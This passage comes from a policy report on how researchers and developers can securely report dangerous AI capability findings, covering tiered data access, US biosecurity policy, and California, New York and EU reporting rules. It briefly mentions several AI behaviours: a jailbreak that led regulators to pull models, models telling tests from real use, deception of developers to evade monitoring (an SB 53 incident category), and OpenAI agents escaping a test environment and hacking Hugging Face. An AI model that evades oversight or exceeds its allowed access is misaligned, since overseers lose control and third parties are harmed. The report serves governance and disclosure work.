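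The team first spent ten months working in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to improve the software. It delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the improvements, much as people who find software flaws wait for a patch. But readers could still learn from the paper how to look for new gaps, and the experts the team consulted disagreed about how much to publish. According to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, *Science* rejected the first version because its description, though safer, was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the study.

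The authors then arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to hold the sensitive data and software. Access works as follows:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS and gives their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
3. An approved applicant signs an agreement on how they may use the material, including a promise not to disclose it.
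4. IBBIS then releases data or code. It sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.

The arrangement also provides for opening the material once the danger has passed, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the system indefinitely. IBBIS or its successor therefore has a budget and a duty to answer requests even in twenty years, when the authors may have moved on.

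IBBIS has answers to two of the questions the Geneva group couldn't resolve: who qualifies and who decides. Microsoft's account gives less detail on the other two, and doesn't specify how IBBIS sends the files, what security a recipient's computer must have, or what happens to someone who breaks the agreement.

The gatekeeper, IBBIS, also has close ties to the authors. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS as a contributor, along with employees of DNA companies. People who know the material are well placed to judge its hazards, but a critic who suspects an error in the study must ask an organisation that helped produce it for the evidence. Allowing appeals to an independent reviewer would help, but it would add another reader.

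Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. Journals had accepted simple redaction before. In 2013, for example, one let researchers withhold the genetic sequence of a newly discovered botulinum toxin that had no known treatment.

The toxin study was an easier case than the H5N1 papers. The main defenders had their fix before publication, and the researchers who want to repeat the work are probably far fewer than the laboratories that track flu. No country had supplied samples in exchange for a share of the results. A private non-profit can also turn down an applicant without causing a diplomatic dispute. The system opened only in October 2025, so it is too early to tell whether it prevents leaks.

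### Graded access to biological data

Some biosecurity specialists want to grade data before anyone writes a paper about it. They worry that a public collection of results on dangerous viruses could help someone train an AI model to design worse ones. Early, limited evidence supports this concern. In one test, extra training on viral data made a model better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

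*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares two proposals from early 2026. The first, a policy article in *Science*, would sort biological data into levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, by how much the data is likely to add to dangerous AI capabilities. It aims to restrict only the most worrying data and leave other research open. The second comes from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) would control access to the AI tools themselves, with tighter conditions for riskier tools.

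Grading the data takes effect earlier, because a developer who never gets the data can't train a model on it. Grading the tools could still help when the data is already public, as much of it is, but only if the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because a university group that has released its model for download can't start vetting users. Either proposal would also give a small laboratory new work, such as checking applicants and keeping records. IBBIS can do this work only because it has funding for it.

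A common scale would make hazardous findings easier to report. A finder could state the level in the first message to an official without describing the contents, and both would know what protection the file needed. But the level, like a Traffic Light Protocol label, should stay out of the subject line.

### US policy since July 2026

US policy on dangerous biology has changed repeatedly since the H5N1 dispute. The government issued rules in 2012, 2014 and 2017, then combined and expanded them in a policy that took effect on 6 May 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*. An executive order that month called for a replacement, which the White House approved on 20 July 2026.

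The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) focuses on preventing experiments. It bans federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. The list includes making an agent spread more easily and changing which species it infects. An independent body must review proposals that might meet the definition. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. It would probably be hard to get federal funding for Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments today, and without the experiments there would be no papers to redact.

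NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to NIH-funded scientists, gave agencies 90 days from the policy's release to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Research already flagged as potentially dangerous had to stay paused until NIH had its own requirements in place.

The policy has much less on communicating results. If a journal asks authors to identify work of this kind, the authors must describe their precautions, any steps their funder required to limit information risks, and where their institution's review stands. Journals "should consider" their own review procedures, and editors could examine such papers more strictly than others. A project's safety plan may include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national or research security. ASPR (2026),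 the health department's preparedness agency, adds on a page of the same title that the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing basic or applied work.

Under these provisions, NIH would have learned of the H5N1 results sooner. The provisions don't create the secure sharing mechanism that all sides of the board called for in 2012. Journal editors could still receive a paper that is too dangerous to print in full but too useful to suppress, and they would have to find an organization like IBBIS themselves to manage access to the details.

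The policy requires federally funded scientists who find that their work may be dangerous gain-of-function research to stop at once and tell their institution and funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must also report privately funded work of this kind every year. Agencies are to treat those annual reports as proprietary business information where appropriate, which may help keep them out of public-records releases. But the policy sets no standard for sending the 24-hour notice, so a scientist could meet the deadline with an ordinary email that describes the virus.

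None of this applies to the four researchers. They have no federal money and no biological agent, and the policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy gives that group no role in receiving reports from outsiders.

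## Why AI capability results fit these standards poorly

The US biology policy lists the kinds of experiment it covers, but officials have nothing as definite for a *capability result*, which is evidence of what an AI model can do or help a user do. The older channels are also built for a sender with one thing to protect, such as a document or a virus sequence. The four researchers have several, and a thief could use each differently.

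### The parts of an AI result

The table divides the researchers' finding into five parts and adds a sixth, the *model weights*. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer watching. The breakdown is original analysis and doesn't come from any official scheme.

| Part | What it would give an adversary | Who needs it in order to act | Suitable channel |
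|---|---|---|---|
| The bare fact that a model crossed a danger threshold | A reason to try that model | Senior officials, the developer, and companies that can prepare | A short message that names neither model nor task, with details once a contact replies |
| The score | A measure of how much help to expect | Officials who set priorities, and other developers | Encrypted email with a label limiting who may share it |
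| The test tasks | A list of the steps that experts consider important | Government testers who will repeat the study | An encrypted file for named testers |
| The elicitation method (the prompts, tools or training that brought out the ability) | A way to get the same help from the model | The developer's safeguards staff and a few testers | An encrypted file for named people, who delete it after the fix |
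| The transcripts | The help itself, without needing the model | A few biologists who can judge the answers | Reading on the team's laptop, or a hand-delivered encrypted drive |
| The model weights | The ability itself, with no safeguards or monitoring | Usually nobody outside the developer | Supervised access on the developer's computers, or a copy in a secured government facility |

An official deciding whether to call a meeting needs only the finding and the score. The developer's engineers need the elicitation method to block it, but they can produce their own transcripts. Biologists need some transcripts because the score doesn't show whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory. A single secrecy level for the whole package would either expose the transcripts to too many people or keep the warning from people who could use it.

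*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a coarser division. Details of how a company builds its models would go only to governments, while evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to other developers and independent experts. That evidence includes both a model's test score and the prompts used to get it. Rival developers could use the score to decide what to test in their own models, but if they all received the prompts too, many more people could leak them.

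Another reason to protect the test tasks is that a model can learn the answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale keeps the questions private because models come to fit too closely to tests that circulate widely. The tasks therefore have to stay secret from developers too, although a developer may reasonably ask which questions its model answered too well. The four researchers could give the developer a few examples and save the rest for a second test after the fix.

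### No category and no agreed threshold

Government staff usually decide what to mark as secret by consulting a *classification guide*, which records an authorised official's rulings on particular facts. A guide for a missile can list its range and speed, but a guide for AI results would have to specify which tasks matter and how much help with them is too much. No published US guide appears to do this.

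Many experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The proposal borrows a definition from a 2023 executive order, which covered models that "substantially" lower the barrier for non-experts seeking certain weapons but set no threshold. When definitions are vague, a company that fears punishment for silence may send the government everything, while one that doubts the law protects its reports may send too little.

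Developers that set numerical thresholds sometimes have to move them. Anthropic describes one such change in the *system card*, or public test report, for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026. In one trial, people with PhD-level expertise used the model to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures in each protocol. Anthropic had earlier treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it considered closer to what a real laboratory would require. An average of three would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. The actual average was 6.6, which crossed neither. But if a guide had classified any result past the developer's threshold as Secret, the developer could have changed what was secret by moving the threshold.

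Export-control law may apply to these results, and it discourages reporting. Hersman points out that a company can face civil and criminal penalties for transmitting controlled weapons-related findings, so its lawyers may consider it safer not to report them.

A government could still write useful rules without settling how dangerous every capability is. It could start by treating the parts of a result separately, for example by restricting prompts that reliably produce instructions for listed pathogens but leaving scores unrestricted. Officials may already have written similar rules for the classified cyber tests that the White House ordered. But outsiders couldn't read classified rules to learn how to mark a report.

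### The model keeps running

A secret document is fairly safe once every copy is locked away. But locking away the researchers' transcripts would leave the chatbot on sale, and anyone who found the right prompts could get similar transcripts from it.

The US government responded to the disputed jailbreak of June 2026 by making Anthropic take down both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June, according to Hersman, and Anthropic restored them on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) identifies the report behind the decision as Amazon's. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied". Anthropic called the national security concerns unspecified, according to PBS NewsHour. A developer can't fix a problem until someone describes it, so officials who withhold a finding from it may have no option except to shut down the whole model.

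Taking a model down contains the danger, which protecting the report can't do, but only until someone else downloads or steals the weights. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 that put the leading American developers at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. Reuters could not verify this. If the rating is right, a foreign intelligence service might do better to steal an unreleased model than to intercept a report about it.

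Anthropic ran many of its biological tests on "helpful-only" versions of Opus 4.6, which lack the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. An adversary who read those results would still need a way past the public version's refusals. A report should therefore specify which version the testers used, because a dangerous answer from the public version needs a much faster response.

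### Checking a claim requires the model

Specialists could assess much of the bird flu research by reading the manuscripts. Transcripts from an AI model are weaker evidence, because the sender may have picked the worst ten from a thousand, and a specialist can only find out how typical they are by running the model.

Checking a capability result can take a lot of computing and staff time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week to assess Opus 4.6's cyber abilities before release. CAISI and other government bodies gave the model hundreds of challenges and tested how well it helped human specialists. The work used tens of millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and some sessions lasted several days. The check also produced more hazardous findings, because the testers discovered new flaws in real software that CAISI then had to report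 to the software's maintainers.

The NSA also wants access to AI models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, although its deputy director did not say which companies take part.

Any official can check the four researchers' finding by buying a chatbot account, but the developer may log what the official types. Checking the prompts this way sends them to the developer, whether or not the team has agreed, and they may be the most sensitive part of the finding. Running the model on government computers avoids that problem, but it requires the developer's consent and creates another copy of the weights to guard.

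The team can reduce the work by sending the exact model version, dates, settings and scoring rules, so that an official can repeat a small part of the study. It should do so quickly, because if the developer updates the model before anyone checks, the transcripts may be the only evidence left.

### How long secrecy is useful

A government may keep a weapon design secret for decades because few others can work it out, but an AI capability often spreads without anyone leaking it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warned in 2024 that less advanced models may later match the best models of that time. It also warned that *scaffolding*, extra software that gives a model tools or breaks its work into steps, may bring out the same ability in a model already in use.

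Some evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Scale tested about 30 leading models on DualChem. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%, so a dangerous answer from the best model may often be available elsewhere. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on one set of influenza tasks, below the 0.89 scored by the company's earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. More than one AI company reported the encryption weaknesses announced in December, according to Matishak and Martin, though the government did not reveal whether any of the companies had found the same weakness. This evidence does not show how long models with downloadable weights take to catch up, which matters most because nobody can withdraw them.

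Suppose a freely downloadable model will match the researchers' chatbot in nine months. An agency that takes 30 days to decide whether to classify the result uses up a ninth of that time. If DNA companies need ten months to improve their screening, as they did for the AI-designed toxins, they will finish a month late even if nobody leaks anything. The usual ten-year classification would continue for more than nine years after the capability became public.

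A nine-month delay is still useful if defenders learn of the danger at the start and use the time. Some parts of a result also become less useful to an adversary sooner than others. Once many models have the ability, an adversary learns little from the first model's score, and the prompts are much less useful once the developer blocks them. Working instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, however, stay dangerous. The team could therefore propose an early publication date for the score and no date for the transcripts.

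### False alarms and missed dangers

A capability result is less settled than a blueprint because it depends on how hard the testers tried. Anthropic's staff gave Opus 4.6 search and other tools, rewrote their prompts after studying its failures and reported the highest score from several versions of the model. They were looking for the upper limit of what it could do, so these were sensible choices, but a tester who made fewer attempts could get a much lower figure. If a model solves a task on one try in five, its chance of solving it at least once in five tries is

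1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Two honest teams could therefore report 20% and 67% for the same model and task.

Studies with people are also hard to interpret. In the virus protocol trial, participants using Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, while an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 had scored 0.61. The lower score may not mean the newer model was less helpful, because its users had three days and the earlier group had four. In another trial, Anthropic divided 20 biologists with PhDs into a group that could use the model and a group that had only the internet. The first group scored about twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any plan likely to succeed. An official who heard only one of these findings might raise an alarm or ignore the study, depending on which one they heard.

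Tests can also miss a danger. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's newsletter review of the system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell a test from real use, even when it doesn't say so. If it behaves differently in tests, the results may be misleading. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 did so well on most of its automated biology tests that those tests could no longer rule out the more serious level of danger. The company relied instead on trials with people and on expert testers, who found the model useful for summarising research but inconsistent at producing new ideas.

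False alarms could easily outnumber real ones when dangerous models are rare. In a hypothetical case, officials receive test results on 100 models, five of which are dangerous. If the test catches four of the five and wrongly flags a tenth of the others, it produces about 14 alarms, only four of them correct.

US classification rules resolve this uncertainty in favour of openness, while cautious developers do the opposite. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says the company released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Given the same evidence, an official following the US rules might leave the test results open.

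Researchers who are unsure of a result should still report it and state its limits. In this case, the four researchers should say how many attempts they allowed, how they chose the transcripts and what the group without the chatbot could do. This information is mostly harmless, and an official needs it to decide whether the claim deserves an expensive check.

### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a developer's knowledge

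Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because a model's answer might itself be Restricted Data. A developer's uncleared staff can't reliably recognise such an answer because they have never seen the secret designs. A cleared weapons scientist might have to decline to comment.

Anthropic leaves testing its models for dangerous nuclear information to the government and runs no such tests itself. Since February 2024 it has had a formal partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA specialists began trying to get this information out of Claude 3 Sonnet that April. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose what the specialists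 found.

In a later account of the work, Anthropic explains how it used secret expertise to build a public safeguard:

1. NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year.
2. They wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it.
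3. Anthropic turned the list into a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless.
4. It used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran the classifier on them and sent the results back.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and the two sides repeated the process to improve it.

The NNSA and Anthropic used artificial prompts because the agency had to keep some information classified and the company had to protect its users' conversations. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, the NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance" from its evaluations. Anthropic therefore learned enough to build a filter, but probably not enough to judge how dangerous an unfiltered answer would be.

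The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed made up 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. If the set contained 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have roughly a one-in-twelve chance of flagging none of those 81, and that error rate would be unworkable across millions of ordinary chats. In use, the filter wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, until another system reviewed them together and identified them as talk about the news. It also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

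Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise of nuclear safety "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. But a model trained on public documents might piece those secrets together, much as Howard Morland did for his article in *The Progressive*. Finding out whether Claude can do this requires testing, and the people who know the answer can't publish it.

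Giving clearances to some of the developer's staff would help, since they could then read the full results. Hersman expects clearances to remain slow and to go to only a few people, all of them US citizens. Those people would also have to guide uncleared engineers without revealing what they had read.

Relying on one agency is also politically risky. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson then told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the technology (*Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*). The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, lists chemical and biological weapons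 among the areas tested but not nuclear weapons. The omission doesn't show that nuclear testing stopped, but if it did, a company without its own nuclear tests would have little to replace it.

### What the public learns about withheld results

Developers and governments now regularly announce that someone has tested a model but do not publish the result. The Opus 4.6 system card gives Anthropic's own biological scores in detail, but it has only a short paragraph on a week of biological testing by CAISI. The card reports that CAISI and other government bodies assessed whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and useful ideas to experts, but it does not give their findings.

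Anthropic also promised CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, its British counterpart, a "minimally redacted" copy of its capabilities report. The card's section on these outside assessments doesn't explain what the company removed, how it would send the copy or who could read it. The transfer may well have been secure, but outsiders have no way to tell, and a team looking for a model to follow can't learn from the section how to share such a report securely.

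The government has disclosed even less about the encryption weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). An official refused to name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, quotes the agency's statement that the companies had engaged with the government to "responsibly disclose" what they found. It isn't clear from that wording whether they used a classified network, an encrypted file or a meeting. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said he had been briefed, according to Scripps News'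 *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data*, so the government's circle extended beyond its own staff.

Less information may come out in future. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head, and the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes secret safety measures that the government was developing with AI companies, and lawmakers' complaints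 that the government's approach was ad hoc.

Withholding the details is often right, because publishing prompts for making a pathogen would be worse than leaving a system card incomplete. But an outsider can't tell whether officials withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it embarrassed somebody. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions.

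Developers could publish much more about the transfer without publishing the result. They could name the receiving office, the date, the broad reasons for each redaction and whether the recipient was able to run the model. They could also publish a hash of the full report, so an inspector general or a court could later confirm that the government received the same document the developer kept. For a very sensitive finding, even the name of the office might reveal too much, so the developer could publish it later.

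## Channels now open for AI reports

By the end of 2026, AI developers could report to offices in California and Brussels, and New York had a portal ready for January. They could also brief government testers in Washington and London, or warn one another. Anyone considering one of these channels needs to know who may or must use it, what to report and how quickly, what security the recipient promises, and who verifies that promise. The mandatory channels in the United States mostly take reports of harm a model has already caused, so a team that has only found a dangerous capability will struggle to use them.

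### California's portal

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was large.

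Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report any *critical safety incident* to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. The term covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
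3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition only covers cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

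Helping novices with a biological weapon could be a catastrophic risk under this definition, but it becomes an incident only when harm results. So the four researchers' finding is not an incident, and neither is a developer's own discovery that its new model can do the same. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. This keeps Cal OES from receiving many doubtful test results, but the first report about a dangerous capability may arrive after someone has used it.

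The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information a model gives a user if it is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Google's biologists gave a similar reply about their chatbot's answers, so a developer might make the same argument even after an attack.

A frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The report resembles the cautious first notice a finder would send to a stranger, and the developer can add to it later.

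If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, SB 53 instead gives the developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, which could be the local police. The law sets no security rules for this urgent report, so a developer could comply by telephoning a police officer with details about a biological weapon.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries come closest to covering capability results. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Cal OES could therefore learn of a danger before the public can buy the model. But it receives only a summary, which may not contain enough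 detail for a biologist to check the findings.

### What California promises about security

On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, Cal OES invites developers and the public to submit reports "confidentially" through a "secure" portal. The page used the same words in May and August 2026, and did not name an encryption standard, an outside assessor or how long the office keeps reports in either month. The state's Military Department can carry out independent security assessments of state agencies under a California programme, but the results are confidential, and an assessment may not cover the portal in detail.

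SB 53 gives the internal-risk summaries more protection than the incident reports. Cal OES must take all necessary precautions to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The law sets no such requirement for incident reports, although a report of a deceptive model or stolen weights could be more useful to an attacker than a quarterly summary.

Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public-records law, but the exemption for incidents covers "a report of a critical safety incident". If the four researchers uploaded their transcripts, a journalist who requested them could argue that the transcripts describe no incident, and Cal OES would need another reason to withhold them. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional, so the researchers could take the risk of sending the transcripts and have no one read them.

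Cal OES and the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. California's exemption doesn't apply to a federal agency that receives a copy, so the agency would have to rely on the federal exemptions.

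SB 53 also protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. LawAI explains that any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law to the government. This includes reporting that a large developer has broken its own published safety framework, which violates SB 53.

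In the opening scenario, an employee told the four researchers that managers had broken the company's safety policy. If that policy was part of the company's published framework, SB 53 would have protected the employee for reporting the violation to the attorney general, but it does not protect employees for reporting to a non-profit. It does not protect contractors or outside evaluators from retaliation even if they report directly to the government.

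### Missing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The public learned of it anyway because the two companies announced it themselves. SB 53 might not have required a developer that preferred to stay silent to report a similar attack to the state.

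On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and that Bonta accused the company of failing to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents. The suit also alleges a public nuisance, and Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that the company had shared information with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the case yet.

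In August, OpenAI called for California's SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says the state must ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents, and treats the sorting of incident information as a choice California still has to make.

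California Attorney General Rob Bonta can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but don't face that penalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing against using SB 53 as a national model, but its description matches the law, which requires no outside audit. If a developer wrongly decides that an event falls below the reporting threshold, the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may never learn of it.

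### New York and Illinois from 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its portal on 10 November 2026 so that large developers could register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, will receive the reports. Members of the public may also use the channel, though, as in California, the office doesn't have to review what they send.

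The act follows SB 53 closely but gives developers less time. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a company's engineers reach that belief at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the report is due in New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if they are still investigating. California would allow until Tuesday of the week after next. New York also requires developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and Infobae notes that this warning does not replace the 72-hour report.

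Large developers must also send the department internal-risk summaries. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says the department wants them within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's security requirements are slightly weaker than California's. DIGIT must take all *reasonable* precautions to limit access to the internal-risk summaries to staff "authorized to know", while California requires all *necessary* precautions and a specific need to know. A manager could satisfy New York's wording by authorising a whole department. DIGIT is also allowed, but not required, to consider the risks before it passes a report on, whereas Californian officials must consider them. However, New York's public-records exemption expressly still applies to a report after DIGIT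 sends it to another government body, which would help if the recipient were a New York agency.

Section 1422 sets no technical standard for the portal, although the Department of Financial Services has experience writing such standards. Since 2017 it has required banks and insurers to encrypt sensitive data and to file a yearly statement on whether they comply with its cybersecurity rules. It could publish a similar statement about the RAISE portal. The state comptroller can audit the department's systems, but a developer that registers this winter will have to send its first reports without knowing what an audit would find.

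A developer may eventually have to submit reports through several state portals. Narayan proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel to share AI safety reports with other states. This would be quicker than building a new system, but each added state would increase the number of people who can read the reports.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements are similar to California's, but it adds independent audits of developers' compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require outside safety auditors. An auditor might find an incident that managers had decided not to report, which would partly answer the criticism of SB 53. But the audits don't cover the state office that receives developers'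 reports, and the auditors will also hold sensitive findings.

New York may follow Illinois. A pending bill called RAISE Act 2.0 would require annual outside audits and a senior officer's certification of each filing, with daily fines for violations, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

### The European Union

The EU is the only one of these authorities that routinely asks developers for detailed capability results. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that break those rules since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with *systemic risk*. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

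Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The duty to report serious incidents applies to all of them, whether or not they signed.

A signatory must give the European AI Office a *model report* by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The report sets out the risks the company looked for, its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. For a biological test, these samples could look much like the four researchers' transcripts. The samples help officials judge whether a score means what the company claims, and choosing them at random makes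 it harder for the company to pick flattering examples.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

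The Code gives much less detail about transmission. A signatory may give the office a public link to its model report or use a sufficiently secure channel that the office specifies. A public link suits a report with nothing dangerous in it. For other reports, the protection of those test samples depends on the channel the office chooses, because the Code doesn't define "sufficiently secure". Signatories may not redact the office's copy unless national security law requires it, so they can't withhold the worst transcripts just because they distrust the channel.

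Once a report arrives, Article 78 of the AI Act applies. Its main duties are as follows:

1. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the act must respect the confidentiality of what they receive, including trade secrets and source code, and protect public and national security interests.
2. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need.
3. They must have adequate and effective cybersecurity measures.
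4. They must delete the data when they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, subject to other law.

The duty to delete is stronger than anything in the California or New York reporting rules, and would have limited the damage in a case like the intrusion into CISA's old chemical security files. But the exceptions are broad. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission can share confidential information with non-EU regulators that have agreed to protect it.

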